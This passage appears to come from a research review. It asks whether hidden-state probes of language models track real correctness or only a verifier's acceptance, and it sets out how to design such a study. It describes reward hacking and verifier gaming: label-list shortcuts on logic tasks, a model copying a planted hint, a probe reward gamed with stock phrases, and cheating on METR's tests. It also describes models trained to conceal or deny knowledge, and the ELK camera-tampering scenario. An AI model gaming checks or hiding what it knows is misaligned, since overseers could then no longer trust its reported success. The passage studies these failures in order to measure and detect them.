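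Kirin found no clear within-question signal in two other settings, though neither result rules out a modest effect. On GSM8K, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%), and on another Ouro model, it was right in 57% of 102 pairs (46% to 67%). When Kirin used a probe to choose among four finished answers to each logic question, the probe picked a correct one for 27 of the 32 questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. Random choice would average 20.7, and a selector that used only surface features of the answers got 24.

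The logic result may not conflict with Bulut's null result. Kirin's responses were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens could cover a good part of the reasoning, whereas long chains on maths problems may have barely begun by then. Comparing the two kinds of task at the same fraction of the typical response length would test this directly.

### Results that still need a within-task test

Yuan and colleagues compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, but only with probes at the end of the reasoning. They made no such comparison for their result on the first reasoning step. Bulut points out that in the weakest case, the two groups' average scores differed by just 0.13 standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54.

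It is harder to explain the results of Zhang and colleagues' provisional-answer probes by problem difficulty, because one chain can contain both right and wrong answers and the probe's accuracy rose during the reasoning. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem comparison would substantially shrink the reported results, but did not reanalyse the study's data. HSRM's results suggest that some signal would remain, since it also uses hidden states from answers the model has already written. The amount is uncertain, because HSRM's within-task AUROCs range from about 0.54 to 0.88 depending on the model, the dataset and the part of the response it uses.

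## Changing internal states and letting the verifier score the outcome

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing a hidden state while the model is working, letting the model finish, and having a verifier score the result. The task is the same with and without the change, so task difficulty cannot explain a difference in success.

### Copying, adding and removing

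*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run the pencil problem twice, once asking for steps and once for the answer alone. They then copy the state at "84" in the first run into the last prompt position of the second run, at the same layer. The later layers use the copied state, and the verifier checks whether the second run now gives 79.

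*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the state, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Ablation* removes something. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, it computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If $h = (2, -1)$ and $\hat{v} = (0.8, 0.6)$, then $h \cdot \hat{v} = 1$ and ablation leaves $(1.2, -1.6)$, which has no component along $\hat{v}$. Researchers can also ablate a whole part of the network by setting its output to zero.

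If ablation lowers success more than comparable damage elsewhere does, the model probably needed what the researcher removed. If a patch raises success, the copied state was enough to change the outcome in that setting. A probe cannot establish either. However, a model may need the ablated direction for reasons unrelated to correctness, and a patch may raise success through a mechanism that is absent from unedited runs.

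### Four interventions that did not correct errors

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error probe to raise success on maths problems, only two of which change hidden states. None worked reliably, and they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

One of these was a form of steering that subtracted $\alpha$ times the state's component along the probe's weights, so $\alpha = 1$ is ablation. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 53% to 55–56% at moderate strengths and fell to 47% at $\alpha = 8$. For the 7B model, it rose from 60% to 64% at $\alpha = 8$. These changes are small, and if they measured accuracy on 200 problems, the number they used to test the probe, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

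The formula multiplies the component by $1 - \alpha$, so at $\alpha = 8$ it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. A state that pointed away from error would then point strongly towards it. The strongest setting may therefore harm sound attempts, although it is meant to repair faulty ones.

Yuan and colleagues' other edit was patching, which they used on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They copied states from a correct attempt into a new one, either replacing the new attempt's states or blending the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

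| Change | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blend in 30% of the correct attempt's states | 52% | 20% |
| Blend half and half | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, $\alpha = 2$ | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues report that patching made the output incoherent, and treat this as their strongest evidence against a causal role. However, an equal blend of the two states did more damage than full replacement in both models. The average of two normal states may be a state that the model never produces and cannot continue from. If so, the collapse would be weak evidence about what the correct attempt's states contain.

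The samples also seem to be very small. Every figure for the 7B model is consistent with a sample of 15 attempts. If that was the sample size, subtracting the error direction raised the number of passes from five to seven, and 15 attempts are too few to show whether the direction matters.

The remaining two interventions do not change the hidden states. In one, the probe chose among 12 attempts at each problem. For the 3B model, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe was right 70% of the time, random choice 72% and a majority vote 75%. This tests how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem, so the poor result is evidence against the *diagnostic* half of the conclusion.

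In the other, the researchers asked the model to revise its answer. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point, because the model mostly could not fix its mistakes, so even a perfect error signal would hardly have helped.

### Patches that recover the right answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had much more success with patching in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when asked to reason step by step, but only 8.7% when told to give just the answer. The researchers copied the state of a single token from the step-by-step run into the end of the answer-only prompt. At least one such patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those on which the written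 reasoning had failed.

The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any one of many patches gives the right answer. A chain of 170 tokens, patched at 16 layers, allows 2,720 tries. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer, so most successes depended on what the state contained. But the 99.5% should be compared with the share of problems that random vectors solve at least once, which might also be large with so many tries.

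Many patches may work by getting the model to reason despite the instruction not to. Patched models were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when they gave only a final answer, little better than with no patch. Patching a single location in the first quarter of the chain recovered up to 80% of the problems once the model had enough room to write. States that early could hold the facts of the problem and a tendency to write steps, without holding the solution. Patching in states from a different problem's reasoning would show how much of the effect comes from that tendency.

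In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, two of the same researchers extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that gave the right answer when patched in and subtracted half the average of the rest. They then rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

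| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The 85% does not mean that the model could solve 85% of new questions this way, because the researchers had to compare every patched answer with the correct answer to that same question to build each direction. The problem is clearest on true-or-false tasks. If the correct answer is "True", the recovering states are the ones that made the model write "True", and their average may encode little else. On one such task, rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 100%, with outputs about three tokens long. A useful control would build a direction from the states that led to one particular wrong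 answer. If rotating towards it produced that answer just as reliably, the directions would be encoding answers rather than an ability to find them.

The last row of the table is evidence against a general direction for correctness. The researchers also trained a predictor to find the direction from the prompt alone, but it brought no gain. The average direction did raise Llama's accuracy on two arithmetic tasks, from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. Writing out steps matters most on these tasks, which again suggests that part of the effect is to start the model reasoning.

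### Why a failed edit proves little

The same study shows that an edit's effect can depend heavily on how often the researcher applies it. Rotating Llama's state once towards the average of the recovering states gave 80% accuracy, while repeating that rotation at every generated token gave 6%. Someone who had tried only the repeated rotation might have concluded that these states have no useful effect on the answer.

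The effect of steering also depends on the direction chosen. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, $h_1 = s + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $s$ is related to success and $n$ is noise. The best probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But successes and failures differ only in $h_1$, along $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's weights would also change $h_2$, which is unrelated to success. The researchers found a large mismatch of this kind in their own probes. The median cosine between the probe weights and the direction in which the two groups differed was about 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means identical directions. Yuan and colleagues steered along probe weights, so their edits may have missed the relevant direction.

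Accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. A model could use an error signal to decide whether to check its work or how confident to sound, and neither would necessarily correct the arithmetic. It might also hold the same information at many layers and tokens, so removing it in one place changes little. The results of Yuan and colleagues support only the narrower conclusion that these particular edits did not reliably raise accuracy. A null result would be more convincing if the same edit, at the same strength, had changed something else, such as the model's stated confidence.

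### Parts that a model needs

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether a model recognises its own correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The trained model marks each attempt "(this works)" or "(not 28)", and simple arithmetic is enough to check whether the mark is right.

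The researchers looked for *attention heads*, parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number. In tests on 300 problems that the model had solved, disabling all 33 heads, or just three of them in one layer, made the model reject nearly all of its correct solutions and keep searching.

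This is good evidence that the model's check depends on those heads, but it is less clear whether the heads perform the check or only supply the target. The researchers chose them because they read the target, and the model can't check whether it has reached a target it can't look up. The comparison with randomly chosen heads doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because most heads don't read the target at all.

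The result does not directly contradict Yuan and colleagues either, because CountDown states the target in the prompt, whereas a typical maths problem gives the model nothing to compare its answer with. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a more general reasoning model, was also harder to disrupt. With 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually rejected a correct solution at first and then identified the mistake. It probably has several ways to check an answer, which is one reason an edit in a single place can fail.

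It is harder to show that a model needs a particular internal state to write *correct* code, and not just to write code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied Gemma-2-2b on basic Python problems, counting a program as correct if it passed all three tests. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list. Tahimic and Cheng chose the feature whose rate of activation before correct programs most exceeded its rate before incorrect ones.

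Steering towards this feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The model originally solved 29.9% of the problems. If these rates hold for all the problems, steering would gain 2.8 percentage points of accuracy and lose 4.4, so overall accuracy would fall.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when another feature predicts an error. That feature flagged 98.5% of the incorrect programs, with a precision of 70.3%. But about 70% of all programs were incorrect, so flagging every program would do about as well. By these figures, the feature flags about 98% of programs, including nearly all the correct ones.

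Removing the first feature from the model's weights had a much larger effect, breaking 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code. Their example supports this, since the edited model wrote comments or nothing at all. But a test suite fails both an empty file and a subtly wrong program, so the 83.6% is not evidence that the feature represents correctness.

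Even edits to an unrelated feature can repair some programs. In another test, removing the unrelated feature fixed 5.5% of the incorrect programs, more than steering towards the chosen feature did. A small disturbance can have much the same effect as running the model again, and some failed attempts will pass on a second try.

### A probe as a training reward

A researcher can also change hidden states indirectly, by training the model to raise a probe's score. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on CountDown in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The results need replication because this is a student project report for a Stanford course and the experiments used only one very small model.

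The probe was an excellent predictor of correct answers before training. The researchers then used its score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, which would have looked like success without the external verifier, but accuracy according to that verifier fell from 57% to 32%.

A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, suggests that training failed because the model learned to produce stock features that had accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data, without solving the problem. By the end, every response contained at least three of seven such features, which included "let me" and "step by step", compared with only 15% of responses from a model rewarded by the verifier. Multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then score at most 0.1.

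Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction a causal role it had lacked. After training, at one of the three strengths tested, steering along the probe's direction gave an accuracy 8.3 percentage points higher than steering along a random direction. Most of that gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. With about 100 attempts per condition, this is weak evidence that training changed the direction's role.

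### Random directions, broken output and changed formats

Before training, one of the random directions in the same project raised accuracy from 57.7% to 63.9%, a larger gain than any Yuan and colleagues got from steering. Researchers should therefore compare a steering direction with many random ones of equal size, applied at the same layer and tokens. The spread in accuracy across the random directions shows how much accuracy can change by chance. For patching, states from other problems are a stricter control than random vectors, because the model can process such states normally.

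Researchers also need to check that the output still makes sense. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted patched outputs into seven kinds, including noise and empty text, which helps distinguish a wrong solution from a broken model. For code, reporting how many failed programs still run would help.

The verifier can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of correct ones because of their format, and the model is right 60% of the time. The measured success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If an edit makes the model write plainer answers, so that the checker rejects only 5% of correct ones, the measured rate rises nine points to 57%, although the model solves no more problems than before.

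Length limits can have the opposite effect. In the experiment that rotated the state at every token, outputs averaged about 110 tokens and the limit was 128, so some failures may have been cut-off answers. The researchers had already excluded three tasks because they could not extract answers reliably after patching. Where exclusion would remove too much data, a second verifier or a person could regrade a sample of outputs from both conditions, with no indication of which came from edited runs.

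## When passing the check and succeeding at the task come apart

Suppose a probe trained on a verifier's verdicts predicts them well on new attempts, even among attempts at the same task. It may have learned to detect that the work is right (the *correctness* reading), that this particular verifier will pass it (the *acceptance* reading), or that the model takes it to be right (the *belief* reading). Belief here means only that the model's internal states encode an assessment of the work, whether or not its text expresses it.

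The three coincide on most attempts. The example verifier from earlier made 80 errors in 1,000 attempts, so a probe that tracked correctness perfectly would match 92% of its verdicts, and one that tracked acceptance perfectly would match all of them. Real probes are usually less accurate than either. A probe that is right 80% of the time could be a mediocre detector of any of the three, and collecting more ordinary attempts won't show which one it detects. Finding out requires attempts on which the readings predict different scores.

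| Attempt | Correctness | Acceptance | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, which the model takes to be right, in a form the verifier rejects | high | low | high |
| Popular misconception that the model shares and the verifier rejects | low | low | high |
| Lucky guess that the model takes to be wrong | high | high | low |
| Wrong answer that the model shares with a faulty reference | low | high | high |
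| Shortcut that passes, though the model's internal states mark it as no solution | low | high | low |

Because there are only two possible scores, at least two of the three readings predict the same score in every row, so no single kind of attempt can separate all three. The first two rows can separate them when used together. For example, a probe that gives high scores to the rejected right answers and low scores to the misconceptions fits only the correctness reading.

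The belief column is the hardest to fill in because it requires evidence, independent of both the probe and the verdict, of what the model believes is right. The model's stated confidence is too unreliable for this. Several experiments avoid the problem by teaching a model something and then training it to say something else.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a version of this problem for AI systems that have information their human supervisors lack. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage, the system must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano, Cotra and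 Xu ask how to train an extra output, the *reporter*, to reveal the tampering.

An obvious method, training the reporter on simple cases where people know what happened, could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* expresses what the system has worked out in human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both fit every training example perfectly, so training does not favour the direct translator. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

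If a verifier replaces the person, the human simulator corresponds to a probe that tracks whether the verifier will accept the output. The direct translator corresponds to a probe that tracks whether the model believes the output is correct, and that belief may be wrong. Because verifiers make mistakes on ordinary data, training a probe on their verdicts favours tracking acceptance.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera footage. The diamond is safe in one world, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Because the footage is identical, a human simulator must give the same answers in both. An equivalent test for an answer checker would use two attempts at the pencil problem that both end in 79, one through sound arithmetic and the other through two mistakes that cancel. A probe that only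 predicted the checker's verdict would score them equally. Different scores would count against the probe tracking only the verdict, but wouldn't establish that it tracks correctness, since the two texts differ in other ways too.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran some of the first experimental tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's rule counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so a model should reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78 when the prompt contains "Bob".

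In Alice's contexts, the truth and what the model is about to say are the same, so a probe trained there could be learning either. The two can differ in Bob's contexts, where probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method applied logistic regression to the hidden states from two copies of each prompt, one ending in each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers. In a harder test, the method was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 and 0.87 for the two reference probes, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

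Probes trained on later layers in Alice's contexts were less dependable and sometimes followed the model's wrong output in Bob's. The last layer still encoded the correct label, since a probe trained there with correct labels in Bob's contexts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The last layer therefore carried both the correct label and the model's output, and training data on which the two agreed did not determine which one a probe would use. This is a concern for verdict studies that read the last layer, as David and Zhang and colleagues did.

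Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's wrong labels and tested them in Alice's contexts. These probes didn't simply follow the model's output either. This result is probably the closer parallel to a faulty verifier, because it suggests that a probe trained on systematically wrong labels can learn the labelling rule.

The design favours finding the truth, partly because each model still had to answer Alice's questions correctly, which encouraged it to compute the right answer before applying Bob's error. Most of the experiments also changed the models' weights only slightly. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the best method's recovery in the harder test from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. Training may not similarly encourage a model that has learned to pass a check without solving the task to work out the real solution, so there may be no solution for a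 probe to find.

### Hidden words and denied facts

In two later studies, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to conceal something. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal states. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used three families of models that act on a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One, for example, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective methods wrote the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to hidden states.

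These experiments make a model's beliefs easier to establish, since the researchers put the knowledge there. But a secret word is different from a model's assessment of its own maths, and a method that finds the first may miss the second. The results also suggest that a probe should beat good questioning of the model, not just a single request for its confidence.

*MechELK* (2026) claims a more general result. It combines sparse autoencoders, patching and steering, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same procedure "finds" answers that the model could not have learned. If it did so in 60% of cases, for instance, most of the 78.3% would be weak evidence of knowledge.

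### Logic tasks that models passed without solving

Models can also fail a task and pass the check without being trained to do so. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses a benchmark of logic tasks that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the model's output to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right labels. Some models listed each train's label instead of giving a rule, and their answers passed.

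Helff and colleagues exposed these shortcuts by running a second check on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. The table gives results for the 250 hardest tasks, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed by a shortcut | Shortcuts as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
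| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 task | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 tasks | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 tasks | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 tasks | about 60% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 tasks | 96% |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks. Every row uses the same verifier and tasks, but when GPT-5 passes it has nearly always found a rule, whereas GPT-5 Nano nearly always passes without finding one. A probe trained on the verifier's verdicts for GPT-5 Nano on these tasks would mostly learn to recognise lists, and could still have an excellent AUROC.

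Difficulty could also mislead a researcher who tested a probe on these shortcuts. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the benchmark. A probe that detected only difficulty would give most of them low scores, and so would appear to detect that they were wrong. A fair test would, like Bulut's, make comparisons within a task, in this case between shortcuts and real rules.

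Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers. Their best evidence comes from training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the second check. The first copy began to take shortcuts after about 250 training steps. By step 500, its reward was about 3.5 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the second check would have given. The other copy developed no such gap. But two other OLMo models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning took no shortcuts, so it does not always lead to them.

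Helff and colleagues also write that the shortcuts are not a failure of understanding. That is a claim about what the model believes, which its outputs alone can't establish. GPT-5 Nano's internal states might mark a list as a non-answer, or the model might treat the list as a good solution. They acknowledge that their test can't show whether the strategy is explicit in the model's reasoning. OLMo is an open model, so researchers could look for evidence in its hidden states.

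A verifier's mistakes matter more when a model can trigger them at will. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive *exploitable* if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In an arithmetic experiment they summarise, a checker that wrongly rewarded one word reduced the model's true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When such an error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another case, after training against a flawed model judge, 94% of a model's outputs consisted of the same stock opening. At that point, the verdict indicates little more than the presence of the phrase, and so does any probe that learns to predict the verdict.

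### One model, three time horizons

The treatment of accepted failures changed one recent model's headline result by a factor of more than 20. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tests, and according to the trade publication R&D World, METR wrote that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated.

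| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Counting cheating as success measures whether attempts pass the check, and it gives a figure well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Counting it as failure comes closer to measuring success at the intended task, but may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. In a probing study, it would also remove the attempts that could separate passing the check from doing the task correctly.

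### When the output already gives the shortcut away

A probe is useful for catching shortcuts only if it detects some that a simpler check would miss. In an experiment from July 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong value, and put that value in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

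Linear probes told copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but a one-line comparison of the answer with the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone reached an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, where an early warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, barely above chance.

The researcher then tried to produce a subtler shortcut by rewarding only answers that showed some working. The model went back to doing the arithmetic instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The researcher thinks this happened because training can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes, and this model never wrote out false steps that led to the hint.

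The researcher warns that the study tested one very small model on one toy task, running each experiment once, and that a larger model might well find disguised shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found looked like rules at first, but a second check of the output exposed them. The case for a probe is strongest where no such check exists, but researchers will also struggle to find reliable labels to test the probe in those cases.

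### Coherence in place of correctness

A probe might also respond to whether a step fits what came before it. When the earlier steps are sound, a step that follows naturally from them is usually right. After a mistake, such a step may carry the mistake forward, while a step that repairs it will seem out of place.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAIR* on agents that use software tools over several turns. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether a turn was correct. In their main comparison, a probe on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.77 on the other. They then built a test set in which coherence and correctness conflicted. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance on it, but a probe that used attention statistics, such as how much attention went to earlier turns, stayed well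 above chance.

The result is striking, but the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the test set. According to the main text, all the turns follow a history that contains an error, and the probe has to distinguish turns that continue the error from turns that repair it. According to the appendix, the wrong turns follow a clean history and the correct turns follow a faulty one. In the appendix's design, a probe that gave lower scores after a faulty history, regardless of the turn's coherence, would rank every pair the wrong way round.

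On the second benchmark, the hidden-state probes were 85% to 90% accurate when the error was in the previous turn and 60% to 68% accurate when it was seven or more turns back. This result is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's internal states settle around the faulty history over time, but an error can be that far back only in a long run, and long runs may be harder to judge for other reasons.

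GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty turns and the model under study only read them, so that model's hidden states may differ from those it computes when it makes its own mistakes. The study also used only one model. Its results are therefore suggestive evidence that probes can track coherence, and weaker evidence that they usually do. Coherence is also not quite the same as belief, because a model could recognise an earlier mistake and still have hidden states that reflect how well the next step follows from it.

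### Which readings the evidence excludes

The evidence is strongest against the narrow version of the belief reading, in which a probe detects only what the model is about to say. Middle-layer probes in the models with Alice and Bob often followed the truth when the output was wrong. This result doesn't rule out the broader version, in which the model has an internal assessment that its output doesn't express. The models had learned the correct answers in training, so truth and belief mostly coincided, and the experiment could not separate them.

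Misconceptions separate them better, because the model may be confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes predicted correctness better than measures based on the models' outputs on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, but the two performed equally well on standard questions. This is some evidence against the belief reading. However, a probe can learn from its labels that answers of a certain kind are usually wrong, even if the model does not represent them as wrong. Probes trained on one dataset also had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to their training dataset. Training on several datasets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

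The claim that these detectors and probes track correctness doesn't hold in general. The detectors that scored well against word-overlap labels were partly tracking answer length, and at least some hidden-state probes do badly when an earlier step is wrong. The claim may still be true of a particular probe on a particular kind of task, but a high score on ordinary attempts isn't enough to show that.

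Most of the studies described earlier tested their probes on verdicts from the same verifier that supplied the training labels. A probe that had learned only what the verifier accepts would get the best possible score on such a test, so the evidence so far doesn't rule out that the typical probe trained on verdicts detects acceptance by the verifier rather than success at the task.

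## Designing a study that uses verdicts as its target

Most of the problems described so far are easier to prevent while planning a study than to fix afterwards. Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding model's hidden states partway through a run predict whether its final patch will work. The team runs the open model Laguna-XS.2 ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Silva and colleagues have released a nearly identical collection of 4,991 runs, which gives realistic figures for size and cost.

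### Defining success first

The team counts an attempt as a success if its final patch passes every test that the benchmark specifies. It writes this definition down before looking at any hidden states, because small changes to the definition can relabel many attempts, and the team might be tempted to keep whichever version makes the probe look best.

*SWE-Residual* (2026) is a benchmark built from work that coding agents submitted as complete but that failed the tests. Among its cases from DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks in five languages, the median failed attempt passes 98.4% of the tests, and 53.3% of failed attempts fail only one to three tests. A success threshold of 98% would relabel more than half of these failures as successes. But a patch with a high pass rate is not necessarily nearly right. In the earlier example with 3 failing tests and 200 that must keep passing, an agent that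 changes nothing passes 98.5%.

Timeouts need two rules. If the agent runs out of turns, the team tests whatever patch exists and records that the run hit its limit. The team can then report results with and without such runs. If the testing software stalls, the attempt has no verdict, and the team reruns the tests instead of recording a failure. Limits can change labels a lot. When Kirin allowed 224 tokens per answer on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct.

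The team also checks the verifier. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing agents' failures, uses a benchmark task only if the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. Applying both checks to 500 tasks takes 1,000 test runs, and the team drops any task that fails either check. The team should also record which version of the software reads the test logs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that repairs to that software alone changed the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

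### Auditing passes and fails separately

Next, the team randomly picks 200 accepted and 200 rejected attempts for people to review. Verifier errors cluster by task, so the team spreads each sample over many tasks and weights the results to match the full collection. A single mixed sample could contain too few attempts with the rarer verdict. If the verifier rejected 90% of attempts, for example, 400 random attempts would include only about 40 accepted ones. Sampling by verdict also lets the team directly estimate the two error shares in the attenuation formula, where $a$ is the share of accepted attempts that really failed and $b$ is the share of rejected attempts that really succeeded.

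The reviewers see neither the verdict nor the probe's score. If they knew the probe had scored a borderline patch highly, they might be more likely to accept the patch, which would make the probe look better than it is.

Suppose they find 4 wrong patches among the 200 accepted ones, so the estimate of $a$ is 2%. For an error share $p$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

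where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range. With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 200$, it runs from about 0.8% to 5%. Even finding no errors would leave rates of up to 1.9% plausible.

If 20 of the 200 rejected patches really work, $b$ is 10%, with a range of 6.6% to 14.9%. Across both ranges, a measured AUROC of 0.60 would correspond to a true value between 0.61 and 0.62. Random label errors at these rates therefore matter little when the signal is weak. It is more useful to check whether the errors are related to the probe's scores, so after the review the team compares the scores for correctly and wrongly labelled attempts. With only 24 errors, the team would notice only a strong pattern.

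Error rates can be higher among the tasks that matter most to a within-task comparison. Suppose the model can never solve 200 of the tasks, and the tests accept 1% of failed attempts, independently. The expected number of these tasks with at least one pass in ten attempts is

$$200 \times (1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 19$$

All 19 tasks would look like ones the model sometimes solves, although it solved none of them. The team should therefore review attempts that are the only pass at their task as a separate group, and do the same for attempts that are the only failure.

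Human labels contain errors too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of whether agents notice faulty tool results, one author coded 100 trials without seeing the model judge's labels. With three categories, kappa was only 0.47, mostly because the author and the judge disagreed about whether an agent had acknowledged a problem or explained it away. Merging the categories into two raised kappa to 0.69, with 85.9% agreement, and the study used only the two-category labels. If a second person reviewed some of the patches, the team could see whether its definitions have a similar problem.

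For patches, "uncertain" is worth keeping as a third category. If the reviewers found 4 of the 200 accepted patches wrong and could not decide about another 10, the team would report that between 2% and 7% of the sample was wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

### Adding a second verifier

Reviewers can check only a small part of 5,000 attempts, but a second automatic verifier can check many more. It should work differently from the first, because two similar verifiers may make the same mistakes. For patches, one option is differential testing, which generates new tests to find inputs on which the patch and the reference solution behave differently.

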